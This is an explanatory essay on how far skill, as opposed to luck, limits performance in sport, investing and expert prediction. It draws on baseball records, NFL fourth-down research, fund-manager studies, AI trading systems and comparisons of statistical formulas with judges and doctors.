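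Repetition helps much less with decisions that come up rarely. A government that goes to war once in a generation may improve its chance of winning from 52% to 57% by planning better. That improvement could be worth a great deal, but nobody could tell from the result of one war whether the planning had helped.

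## Skill and luck in professional sport

A baseball team's record depends on both skill and luck, as a poker player's winnings do. In 2026 the best team in Major League Baseball (MLB) won 103 games and lost 59, while the worst, the Colorado Rockies, won 58 and lost 104. Researchers can correct poker results for the luck of the cards, but nobody can correct a baseball record for the luck of a ball landing just inside the line. The records of all 30 teams together still give a good estimate of how much luck contributes.

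### Splitting the spread of records

If all 30 Major League Baseball teams were equally good and every game were a coin toss, their records would still differ at the end of the season. Over *n* games, the standard deviation of the fraction of games a team wins would be 0.5/√*n*. For a 162-game season, this is about 0.039, or 6.4 wins.

Real teams also differ in true strength, meaning the share of games each would win if the season never ended. Luck is as likely to help a strong team as a weak one, so the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, as in the formula in Futureblind's *How to separate luck and skill*:

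observed variance = variance in true strength + chance variance

The final winning percentages in ESPN's *MLB Standings 2026* (2026) have a standard deviation of 0.067, or a variance of 0.00449. Chance accounts for about a third of that variance (0.00154). The remaining variance, about 0.00295, reflects differences in true strength and gives a standard deviation of 0.054, or nearly nine wins.

The same calculation estimates each team's true strength. The team with 103 wins finished 22 above the average of 81. On average, two thirds of such a lead comes from strength, so it was probably a 95-win team that had a lucky year.

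One season gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation of true strength. The records in SHRP Sports' *Final MLB League Standings 2025* (2025) imply a value of 0.059, but Colorado's 43 wins and 119 losses account for more than a third of that year's observed variance. Colorado was probably about a 55-win team with bad luck. Miller's *Final MLB Power Rankings of Regular Season Before 2026 Postseason* (2026) gives the team's betting line before the 2026 season as 55.5 wins, and the team won 58.

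### How often the better team wins

Comparing leagues by their teams' records is harder, because luck affects records more in a short season. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, instead used betting odds for about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016 in the four major North American leagues: MLB (baseball), the NBA (basketball), the NFL (American football) and the NHL (ice hockey).

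A bookmaker's odds imply a probability of winning for each team, and the two add up to slightly more than 100% because the bookmaker takes a margin. In one example, the odds imply 55.9% for the Chicago Cubs and 46.1% for their opponents. With the margin removed, the Cubs' probability of winning is 54.8%. Probabilities calculated this way closely matched how often teams won.

Lopez and colleagues then fitted a model in which the logarithm of the home team's odds of winning is the difference between the two teams' strengths plus an allowance for home advantage. The model allows strengths to change from week to week and between seasons. They then drew pairs of teams at random and calculated the better team's chance of winning on neutral ground.

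| League | Better team's chance on neutral ground (median) | Home team's chance against an equal opponent | Brier score of the betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67% | 62.0% | 0.194 |
| NFL | 64% | 58.9% | 0.226 |
| NHL | 57% | 55.5% | 0.242 |
| MLB | 56% | 54.0% | 0.241 |

Giving both teams a 50% chance in every game would produce a Brier score of 0.25. The baseball odds, which reflect nearly everything the public knows about the teams, improve on that by only 0.009. Researchers have rarely predicted games better than the betting market, so most of the remaining error is probably irreducible.

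A baseball team with a 56% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series about 63% of the time, while a basketball team with a 67% chance wins about 83% of the time. Lopez and colleagues calculate that a 16-team baseball tournament would need series of about 75 games to reward the best teams as reliably as the NBA playoffs do.

A long regular season offsets some of this randomness. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the strongest team finishes with the best record about 31% of the time in MLB. The figure is nearly the same in the NFL, where single games are more predictable but each team played only 16. In the NBA it is 45%.

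### The paradox of skill

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Michael Mauboussin, who writes about luck in sport and investing, said that where both skill and luck affect results, luck matters more as skill improves. He called this the "paradox of skill" and credited the idea to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wondered why no baseball player since Ted Williams in 1941 had got a hit in more than 40% of official attempts over a season.

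Gould argued that the players had become more alike. Williams stood about four standard deviations above the average hitter of 1941. By 2011 the spread had narrowed so much that a hitter equally far above the average would have succeeded only 38% of the time, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus skill in investing* (2012).

The variance formula explains the paradox. Suppose every baseball team improves, but the weak ones improve more and the standard deviation of true strength falls from 0.054 to 0.027. Chance variance stays at 0.00154 because the season is just as long, but the variance in true strength falls by three quarters. Luck's share of the observed variance therefore rises from about a third to about two thirds.

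Luck can decide most results in a league even when its players are far from the limit of human ability, because what matters is how evenly matched they are. Two beginners of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, just like two perfect players. Gould thought that shrinking variation in batting was a sign of players crowding towards a limit. Players would be expected to crowd together near a limit, but this also happens when teams recruit from the same pool, hire each other's coaches and copy each other's methods.

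Like Elo ratings, the strengths that Lopez and colleagues estimated only compare teams with each other. If every NFL team improved by the same amount, the estimates would stay the same.

Olympic marathon times are more informative because they measure runners against a fixed distance instead of against each other. Advisor Perspectives reports that the gap between the men's winner and the 20th-place runner fell from 40 minutes in 1932 to nine in 2008. The winning time fell by about 25 minutes over the same period, so the runners became more alike while the best of them still had a lot of room to improve.

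### Kicking on fourth down

A mistake that every team makes has little effect on the standings, so researchers need evidence other than win-loss records to find it. The economist David Romer found one in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards, and if it fails, the other team takes over where the ball is. Teams therefore usually kick on fourth down, either punting the ball far down the field to the opponent or trying a field goal, which is worth three points. They can also "go for it", which means using the last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards.

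Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used the first quarters of 732 NFL games played from 1998 to 2000. For each position on the field, he estimated how many points an average team with the ball there would go on to outscore its opponent by. After a score, the other team receives the ball, which is worth 0.6 points to it. A field goal is therefore worth a net 2.4 points, and a touchdown, which usually brings seven points, is worth a net 6.4.

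Take a team on fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain, so kicking is worth about 2.4 points. A touchdown attempt succeeds about 45% of the time, and even a failure leaves the opponent trapped next to its own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for it is therefore worth

0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points

In one fourth-down situation in American football, trying to advance the ball would be a better choice than kicking even if it succeeded only 20% of the time, and it raises the chance of winning the game by about 3 percentage points. Teams in Romer's sample faced this decision nine times early in a game and kicked every time.

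Over the whole field, going for it was better on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. They almost never made the opposite mistake, going for it on only nine of the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better.

Teams so rarely went for it on fourth down that Romer had to estimate their chances from third-down plays. But when he looked at 1,338 fourth-down attempts from all four quarters, leaving out the last two minutes of each half, the results almost exactly matched his estimates. He also looked for a loss of momentum after very bad plays and found none. Coaches know things about their players that the averages leave out, but this could explain why they so rarely went for it only if going for it were unusually unpromising on nearly every fourth down.

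Romer roughly estimated that better choices over a whole game would raise a team's chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. That gain is about a seventh of the amount by which the better team's chance of winning typically exceeds 50%. He examined only one kind of decision, so the estimate is weak evidence of how far teams were from the best possible play overall.

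Such an edge is nearly impossible to see in results. By the same test as for the poker professional, a team that gains 2.1 percentage points needs (1.96 × 0.5/0.021)² ≈ 2,180 games, or about 136 years at 16 games a season, to have a 50% chance of showing that the gain is more than luck. But everyone in the stadium can see a failed attempt. Romer suggests that coaches may dislike risking a sudden fall in their chance of winning even when the risk is worth taking. If so, a more intelligent coach with the same preferences might have kicked too.

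A column that ESPN ran after a journal published Romer's paper in 2006 complained that professional football was still ignoring it, although it had been on the internet for more than four years. The number of attempts barely changed for another decade, according to Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025):

| Season | Fourth-down attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
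| 1994 | 463 | 48% |
| 2004 | 456 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 46% |
| 2024 | 766 | 57% |

On fourth down with one yard to go, NFL teams ran a play instead of kicking 42% of the time in 2014 and 71% in 2024. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* reports that teams had made a record 837 fourth-down attempts by the last week of the 2025 season. Punts also fell to a record low, partly because new kickoff rules let teams start closer to the opponent's goal line and kickers can now score from further away.

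Coaches are still becoming bolder on fourth down. In October 2026 Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions went for it on his own 24-yard line late in a game. Smith (2026), in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more*, reports that Johnson's Chicago Bears go for it more often than Campbell's team. The first teams to change could expect a few extra wins. Once every team has changed, none has an advantage, although the league plays better than it did in 2000.

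### The three-point shot

Basketball teams were also slow to use a better option, and they probably lost more by it. The NBA introduced the three-point shot in 1979. Players made only 28% of their attempts in the first season, so teams had good reason to avoid the shot. But since the 1990s players have made about 35%, an average of 1.05 points per attempt. Long two-point shots go in about 40% of the time, an average of 0.8 points.

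NBA teams took about 18 three-point shots a game around 2010 and more than 35 by the middle of the 2020s. A team that replaced ten long two-point shots per game with three-point shots would gain about 2.5 points, if it kept making the same percentage of each. The margin between two equal teams typically varies by about 12 points, so that gain would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%, or nearly seven more wins in an 82-game season.

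The real gain was probably smaller, since defenders adapt and some of the extra shots go to worse shooters. But neither basketball nor football teams needed faster or stronger players to start improving. They had the information for years before they used it, even though their leagues pay enormous sums for small advantages.

### Limits of the body

More intelligence would help a sprinter little. When Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009, he took 0.146 seconds to react to the gun. The rules treat a reaction faster than 0.1 seconds as a false start, so a perfect start would have saved him less than 0.05 seconds, or about half of one percent of his time. After the start, a sprinter has almost no decisions to make, and the result depends mostly on how much force the legs can produce in each brief contact with the ground.

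Better training, technique and shoes can still make sprinters faster, and a very intelligent coach might find improvements that people have missed. But the coach would have to work with a human body and without banned drugs. This limit comes partly from the rules of the sport. Outside the sport, people who wanted to travel faster used a lot of intelligence to build bicycles, trains and cars.

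## Why few investors beat the market

NFL teams took more than a decade to act on Romer's evidence about fourth downs. Pricing mistakes in financial markets usually disappear faster, because anyone who notices one can immediately trade on it for a profit, and the trading corrects the price. If a share costs $50 and a few good analysts work out that it is worth $55, they buy it until the price is close to $55, which leaves little profit for a brilliant analyst who reaches the same conclusion a day later.

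Competitors therefore limit how much a trader can earn. Economists call a market efficient to the extent that its prices reflect the available information. A trader can expect to beat the market only by knowing something the price does not reflect.

An efficient price can still turn out to be far too high or too low, because some facts that affect a company's value, such as the result of next month's drug trial, aren't known yet. A perfect forecaster with only public information would misjudge the value by the same amount, and would earn no more than anyone else.

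### The average investor earns the average return

Suppose the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and return 8% in a year before costs. Index funds, which hold every share in proportion to its value, own $40 billion of them and earn 8%. The other investors own the remaining $60 billion of the same shares, so together they also earn 8%. If choosing shares costs them 1% a year in fees and trading, they are left with 7% on average, even if all of them are extremely intelligent.

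The economist William Sharpe set out this arithmetic in 1991. Fama and French (2010) make the same point in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, writing that before costs, anyone who beats the market does so "dollar for dollar" at the expense of someone who trails it.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, point out two gaps in this argument. First, professional funds could beat the market as a group if individual investors lose to them. Second, index investors have to buy and eventually sell their shares, and a better-informed trader can sell to them only when the market is overpriced. The professionals' total gain is still limited by what other people lose.

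### Why prices cannot be perfect

If prices reflected everything that anyone could find out, research would earn nothing and people would stop doing it. Prices would then no longer reflect the information. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) used this reasoning to show that prices must stay slightly wrong as long as information costs money.

In their model, a share's return has one part that a trader can discover by paying a cost *c* and another that nobody can discover. Traders who don't pay can still learn from the price, but only imperfectly, because it also moves for unrelated reasons. As more traders pay, the price gives away more of what they know, and each of them has fewer uninformed people to trade with. The market settles where paying and not paying are equally attractive. Their equations then imply that

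share of the discoverable information missing from the price = (e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the discoverable part of the return divided by the variance of the undiscoverable part. With *ac* = 0.01 and *n* = 0.25, the price leaves out about 8% of the discoverable information. Halving the cost of research reduces this to about 4%.

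Better computers and AI make research cheaper. In this model, cheaper research makes prices more accurate, but once everyone can use the same tools, traders who pay for research do no better than those who don't. A trader who gets a cheaper method before anyone else can do very well until others get it too.

### How few funds beat their index

Fama and French studied the monthly returns of actively managed US stock mutual funds from 1984 to 2006. Before expenses, the funds' combined return was within about 0.2 percentage points a year of the return on comparable index portfolios. After expenses, it was about one percentage point a year below the index return.

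That average could include some excellent managers, but they are hard to identify from their records. Suppose a manager truly adds 1.25 percentage points a year, while luck moves the fund's annual result by 5 points in a typical year. The manager would need (1.96 × 5/1.25)² ≈ 61 years of results to have a 50% chance of showing that the gain is more than luck, by the test used earlier for the poker professional.

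To distinguish skill from luck, Fama and French looked at all the funds together. They simulated 10,000 histories in which returns varied as much as they really had but no manager had any skill, then compared the spread of results with the real one. After expenses, few funds did well enough to suggest that their managers could cover their costs. Before expenses, the best and worst funds were further apart than luck could explain. The results fit a standard deviation in true skill of about 1.25 percentage points a year, which means only about one manager in 43 adds more than 2.5 points a year.

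S&P Dow Jones Indices, which licenses the S&P 500 to index funds, publishes more recent results. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 67% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. The company's *Measuring the Managers* (2026) reports only three years out of 25 in which most such funds beat the index. Some other groups did better in early 2026. For example, only 38% of funds investing in emerging markets trailed their index, but half a year is too short to tell whether that was skill.

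The record gets worse over longer periods. The investment writer Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that 95% of US stock funds trailed a broad index over the 20 years to 2025. More than half of the funds closed during that time, and the count includes them.

Few investors beat the market over long periods, partly because costs grow in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of time, as in poker. A manager with no skill, costs of 1% a year and the same 5 points of luck trails the index in 58% of single years but in 81% of 20-year periods.

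Fees are only part of the reason most investors trail the market. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* shows that 67% of institutional accounts invested in large companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees. This is consistent with Sharpe's arithmetic, which applies to the average dollar, not to how many accounts trail the market. For instance, when a few huge companies produce much of the market's gain, most portfolios can fall behind by owning too little of them.

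A fund's past success does not reliably predict its future success. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, reports that of the large-company funds with above-average results in 2021, 4.5% stayed above average in each of the next four years. Chance alone would give 6.25%. But of the funds that were above average in 2023, 49% stayed above average in both 2024 and 2025, about twice as many as chance would give. Funds tend to stick to one kind of share, so a streak may only mean that this kind stayed popular.

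Luck may matter so much in investing because the remaining investors, like baseball players, are so evenly matched. Swedroe writes that about 20% of active funds once beat the market before taxes by more than luck could explain, and that fewer than 2% do now. One reason he gives is that there are fewer uninformed investors to win money from.

### Measuring skill in dollars

Berk and van Binsbergen think percentage returns are the wrong measure of skill. Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, beat his benchmark by 2% a month in his first five years, when he managed about $40 million. In his last five years he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to more than $10 billion, so the amount he took from the market each month rose from less than $1 million to more than $20 million.

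Multiplying a fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the fund's size gives the value it adds. By this measure, the average US fund added about $3.2 million a year between 1977 and 2011. Only 43% of funds added any value, and the median fund lost $20,000 a month, while the top 1% each added at least $7.8 million a month. The differences between funds lasted for up to ten years, which is hard to explain by luck.

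This result is easier to reconcile with Fama and French's than it looks. The $3.2 million is about 0.5% of the funds' average size of $648 million. Berk and van Binsbergen attribute roughly half of the gain to diversification, meaning that the funds made it easy for people to own many different shares. The other half, about 0.25% a year, is within the margin of error of Fama and French's estimate of the funds' combined return.

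Berk and van Binsbergen also explain why skilled managers may produce nothing extra for their customers. Suppose a manager's return above the benchmark is *a* on the first dollar and falls by *b* for each further dollar, because large orders move prices and the best ideas run out. With *q* dollars, the manager takes *q*(*a* − *bq*) from the market. This is greatest when *q* = *a*/2*b*, where it equals

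*a*² / 4*b*

For example, suppose a manager's extra return starts at 4% and falls by one percentage point for each $1 billion the manager trades with. The manager makes the most extra money by trading with $2 billion, which earns an extra 2%, or $40 million a year. With $4 billion, the extra return would be zero. Customers keep adding money to a good fund until, after fees, they expect no more than an index fund would give them. The manager's skill then shows up in the fund's size and fees, so the scorecards don't measure it.

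If the manager improves enough to earn 8% on the first dollar, the best size doubles to $4 billion and the profit quadruples to $160 million. So more skill can be worth a great deal even when each manager's profit has a strict limit. This assumes that competitors have not also improved.

### Many small edges

Trading firms can also make a lot of money from forecasts that are barely better than chance. A useful measure of a strategy is its average yearly profit divided by the standard deviation of that profit. If a trader makes *N* independent bets of equal size in a year, this ratio is roughly

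correlation between forecasts and outcomes × √*N*

A correlation of 0.02 means being right only 51% of the time in bets that win or lose the same amount. But with 10,000 bets a year, the ratio is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, so a losing year would happen only about once in 44 years.

The bets have to be independent, which is harder than it sounds. If the outcomes of any two bets have a correlation of just 0.001, because all shares react a little to the same news, the ratio for 10,000 bets falls from 2 to 0.6. Adding more bets of the same kind could never raise it above 0.63. Trading costs matter as much. If a typical bet wins or loses 1% of the amount traded, an edge of 0.02 earns $2 on a $10,000 trade, and a cost of $2 cancels it.

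The best-known success of this kind is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. The fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020). Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, reportedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades. The fund's average return was about twice the standard deviation of its returns, according to figures reported by the research site CXO Advisory. At Mercer's success rate, reaching that ratio would take only about 20,000 independent bets a year, so many of the trades probably overlapped.

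The finance professor Bradford Cornell compared Medallion with an imaginary investor who knew in advance each month whether shares would do better than government bills. That investor would have turned $100 into about $331,000 over the 31 years, while reinvesting everything at Medallion's returns would have produced almost $400 million. The imaginary investor had perfect forecasts but made only 372 decisions, whereas Medallion made a vast number of slightly favourable bets. Medallion also borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets, which accounts for part of the difference.

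Nobody could have turned $100 into $400 million this way. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, calculate that Medallion's first $20 million would have grown to $78 trillion by the end of 2018 if its owners had reinvested all the profits. They regularly withdrew them instead, so the fund made a little over $100 billion in total.

| Year | Size of fund | Trading profit before fees | Return |
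|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $122 million | $66 million | 54% |
| 2000 | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion | 128% |
| 2008 | $5.2 billion | $7.9 billion | 152% |
| 2010 | $10 billion | $5.8 billion | 58% |
| 2018 | $10 billion | $7.6 billion | 76% |

Renaissance closed the fund to outside money in 1993 and held it at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. People who can earn 70% a year would not normally take their money out, so the withdrawals suggest that additional money would have earned far less.

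Renaissance's other funds, which accept outside investors and use different strategies, support this explanation. Two of them returned 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020) reports that three of them lost between 7% and 9% in the first months of 2020, while Medallion made a profit. The same firm ran all of these funds, so a lack of talent probably doesn't explain the difference.

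### Tests of AI investors

Ed deHaan, an accounting professor at Stanford, and three colleagues tested how much professional managers were missing in public information (Walsh, 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). They built an "AI analyst" that used 170 variables, such as interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of companies' reports, to learn how shares with different characteristics tended to perform. It then adjusted the portfolios of about 3,300 US funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020, replacing weak shares with similar ones that looked better while keeping the risk about the same. Each quarter, it started again from the managers' real holdings.

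The managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million per fund each quarter. The AI analyst added another $17.1 million and outperformed 93% of the managers. DeHaan's team spent a year looking for a mistake and found none. The AI analyst relied mostly on simple facts, such as a company's size and how much of its stock people traded, but combined them in complicated ways.

The program may have benefited from hindsight. CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) explains that the researchers retrained it every year on past data only, so the training data never included the returns it was trying to predict. But they chose the variables and the method decades later. The method, a random forest, dates from 2001, so no manager could have used it in 1990. In Croft's *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?*, Sterling Yan, a finance professor at Lehigh University,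 argues that this sort of look-ahead bias inflates the returns in many studies of machine learning.

The result also describes a fund that is the only one with the program. Its gain of $17.1 million a quarter is about $68 million a year. For 1,000 funds to each gain that much with the program, they would have had to take $68 billion a year from other investors while trying to buy the same shares. Suzie Noh, one of deHaan's co-authors, says much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the program.

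Even so, the experiment is good evidence that human managers were below the ceiling. DeHaan thinks a firm could have found much of the same information before modern AI by hiring enough analysts, but that doing so was expensive. Grossman and Stiglitz described this situation, in which the cost of research keeps some public information out of prices.

An earlier AI analyst also predicted share prices better than most human analysts. Cao, Jiang and colleagues found in *From Man vs Machine to Man + Machine* that its advantage was largest for complex companies with a lot of published information. Human analysts remained competitive where they needed knowledge of an industry or institution, for example to value a company's intangible assets.

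Much of what fund managers do is also routine enough for a machine to predict. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained a model that correctly predicted the direction of 71% of active funds' trades. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the trades the model failed to predict tended to do better than the others. If so, an investor could automate most of a typical manager's work and lose little, because the valuable trades are the ones the model can't predict.

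AI systems based on language models are now trading with real money. In July 2026, Scott Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten two companies that build forecasting systems on models such as ChatGPT and Claude. One of them, FutureSearch, was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises. Alexander acknowledged that these profits could be luck, but thought them believable because FutureSearch had done about as well on prediction markets. The founder of the other company, Preseen, told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Alexander also reported that Preseen's system beat every human entrant in a forecasting tournament about finance.

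### When the money runs out

A trader can turn $35 into $2 million, multiplying it by about 57,000, without extraordinary forecasts. The earlier contract sells for 60 cents and has a 70% chance of paying $1. A trader who puts a quarter of their money into it gains a sixth of their total if it pays and loses a quarter if it doesn't. Over many such bets, the money typically grows by about 2.2% per bet, so it takes a little over 500 bets, or two to three a day for seven months, to turn $35 into $2 million.

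The first of these bets costs about $9 and the last about $500,000. Alexander writes that someone who finds a mispriced prediction market can usually bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. AI helps because it can search hundreds of markets a week, but it cannot make other people offer larger bets at bad prices.

Alexander asked the founder whether the AI could do the same again in another seven months. Another 57,000-fold gain would turn $2 million into about $114 billion, more than Medallion made in 31 years. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

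When this happened, the AI had reached a limit on how much money its skill could earn, though its forecasts did not get worse. That limit is little evidence of how much better a forecaster could become. Medallion's owners met the same kind of limit at a much larger scale, and Lynch's falling percentage returns are another example. People who take the small number of successful investors as proof that nobody can forecast better are confusing a limit on profit with a limit on forecasting skill.

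Even the largest of these profits are small compared with the markets they come from. Medallion's 2018 profit of $7.6 billion equals about 0.015% of the $51 trillion that Guo and Liu give as the value of US shares at the end of 2020. A much more intelligent trader could presumably find pricing mistakes that Renaissance missed, including some in larger markets where big orders move prices less. But several such traders would compete for the same mistakes and each make much less, so the largest profits would go to whoever had such a system first.

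## Experts against statistical formulas in medicine, courts and hiring

When traders misprice a share, a rival can profit from the mistake, and the rival's trades move the price. A doctor who sends home a patient with a heart attack, or a judge who jails a harmless defendant, has no such rival and may never hear of the mistake. An expert might therefore remain well below the ceiling even after long practice. Researchers can check this by comparing the expert with a statistical formula, a fixed rule or trained model that combines recorded facts into a prediction without human judgment at the last step. If the formula predicts better from the same facts, the expert was not at the ceiling.

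### Meehl's question

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people. Grove, in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with making this a central question of applied psychology. In a fair comparison, both receive the same facts, such as test scores or a criminal record, and both predict the same outcome, such as whether someone on parole will reoffend. The expert may think the case over or discuss it with colleagues. The formula applies the same calculation to everyone, with weights that researchers usually work out from earlier cases. Those running the comparison then wait for the outcomes and count the errors each method made.

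Meehl had about 20 such comparisons in 1954. Grove and Meehl reported 136 four decades later in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. The rest were roughly ties, which still favour the formula because it costs almost nothing to run.

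Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl says that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. That is slightly too low, because the count was eight, or just under 6%. Grove and Meehl thought that these eight exceptions probably came from chance and from experts who had more information than the formula.

Later work on hiring and university admissions gave a similar result. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means useless and 1 means perfect.

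| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Success in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Some of the smaller differences are doubtful. The experts' figure in the last row comes from only 161 students, and for two of the five outcomes the formula's lead disappears under the strictest correction for weights that fit one sample too closely.

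### Why people lose to simple formulas

Kuncel and colleagues explain the experts' losses with a standard model of judgment. In simplified form,

expert's correlation = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + a term for extra insight

Here *R*ₑ is the correlation that the best formula achieves, *G* measures how closely the expert's usual weights resemble the best ones, and *R*ₛ measures how consistently the expert applies those weights. The last term covers anything useful that the expert sees and the formula leaves out. Kuncel and colleagues report that this term is typically zero or very small.

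Suppose the best formula has a correlation of 0.44 and the expert scores a respectable 0.8 on both weights and consistency. If the expert has no insight that the formula lacks, the expert's correlation is 0.8 × 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.28, the same as the average for job performance in the table. These two moderate weaknesses reduce the correlation by more than a third.

Inconsistency is the easier weakness to demonstrate. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that a judge treats similar cases differently from day to day, and that judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant. Irrelevant details can cause some of this inconsistency. For example, an interviewer may favor a confident candidate for a job in which confidence does not predict success.

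Researchers can remove the inconsistency by building a formula that imitates the expert. They record many of the expert's predictions, work out the average weight the expert gives to each fact, and apply those weights to every case. In the example above, the imitation would reach 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.35, compared with the expert's 0.28. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that such imitations beat 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis. They also beat every psychology student in one group at predicting other students' grades.

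Dawes knew of only one published case in which experts beat formulas built to imitate their judgments. In that study, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and the formulas about 72%. But some of the financial ratios had a few extreme values, and when another researcher rescaled those ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated.

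The weights in these formulas matter surprisingly little. Dawes describes an attempt to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 of its graduate students. The formulas used each student's entrance test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous university. A formula with statistically fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, and one that weighted the three facts equally had a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, though that figure comes from only 23 students and could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction.

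A short calculation shows why equal weights do so well. Take two unrelated facts, measured on the same scale, and suppose the best formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. The correlation between the best formula and one with equal weights is

(2 + 1) / (√5 × √2) ≈ 0.95

Equal weights therefore keep 95% of the best formula's predictive power. The loss is even smaller when the facts tend to go together, as good grades and good test scores usually do. Fitted weights can easily lose more than equal weights when the sample is small, because they also fit chance patterns in it. Dawes recommends having at least 15 to 20 cases for each fact before trusting fitted weights.

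He applied the same idea to marriage, predicting happiness from how often a couple made love minus how often they argued. The rule was right about 40 of 42 couples. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026) warns in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that the order of the questions matters, because people who have just counted their arguments may revise their opinion of the relationship. In one of the later studies, a participant decided to divorce after seeing the count.

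Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and recording relevant facts, but bad at combining them. In one example, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients survived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival.

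### Bail in New York

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 555,000 of these decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released later failed to appear in court. The law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of a defendant failing to appear.

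Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, using the defendant's age, current charges and record, but not race. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model considered riskiest. Of those released, 56% failed to appear and 63% were arrested again.

Testing whether the model would make better decisions is harder, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The judges may have jailed some people who looked dangerous in court in ways the records don't show. If so, the model would underestimate their risk and release them.

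The solution relies on differences in leniency between judges who see similar defendants because a rota assigns their cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The model selects the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well, and researchers compare outcomes for the remaining 80 with outcomes for the strict judge's 80. They know all of these outcomes because the model only adds to the people the lenient judge jailed and never releases any of them.

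The model chose which additional people to jail better than the stricter judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy in which the model made every decision. This policy could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. These larger figures assume that people the judges jailed would, if the model released them, behave like released defendants with similar records. The comparison between lenient and strict judges does not need that assumption, so it is better evidence that the model has an advantage. The size of that advantage is less certain.

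### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors face a similar problem with new blockages in the arteries of the heart, which can kill but cause symptoms like those of acid reflux. The definitive test is expensive and invasive. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied all 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on two thirds of the data to predict the test's result, then used it on the remaining third to look for groups of patients whom doctors had misjudged.

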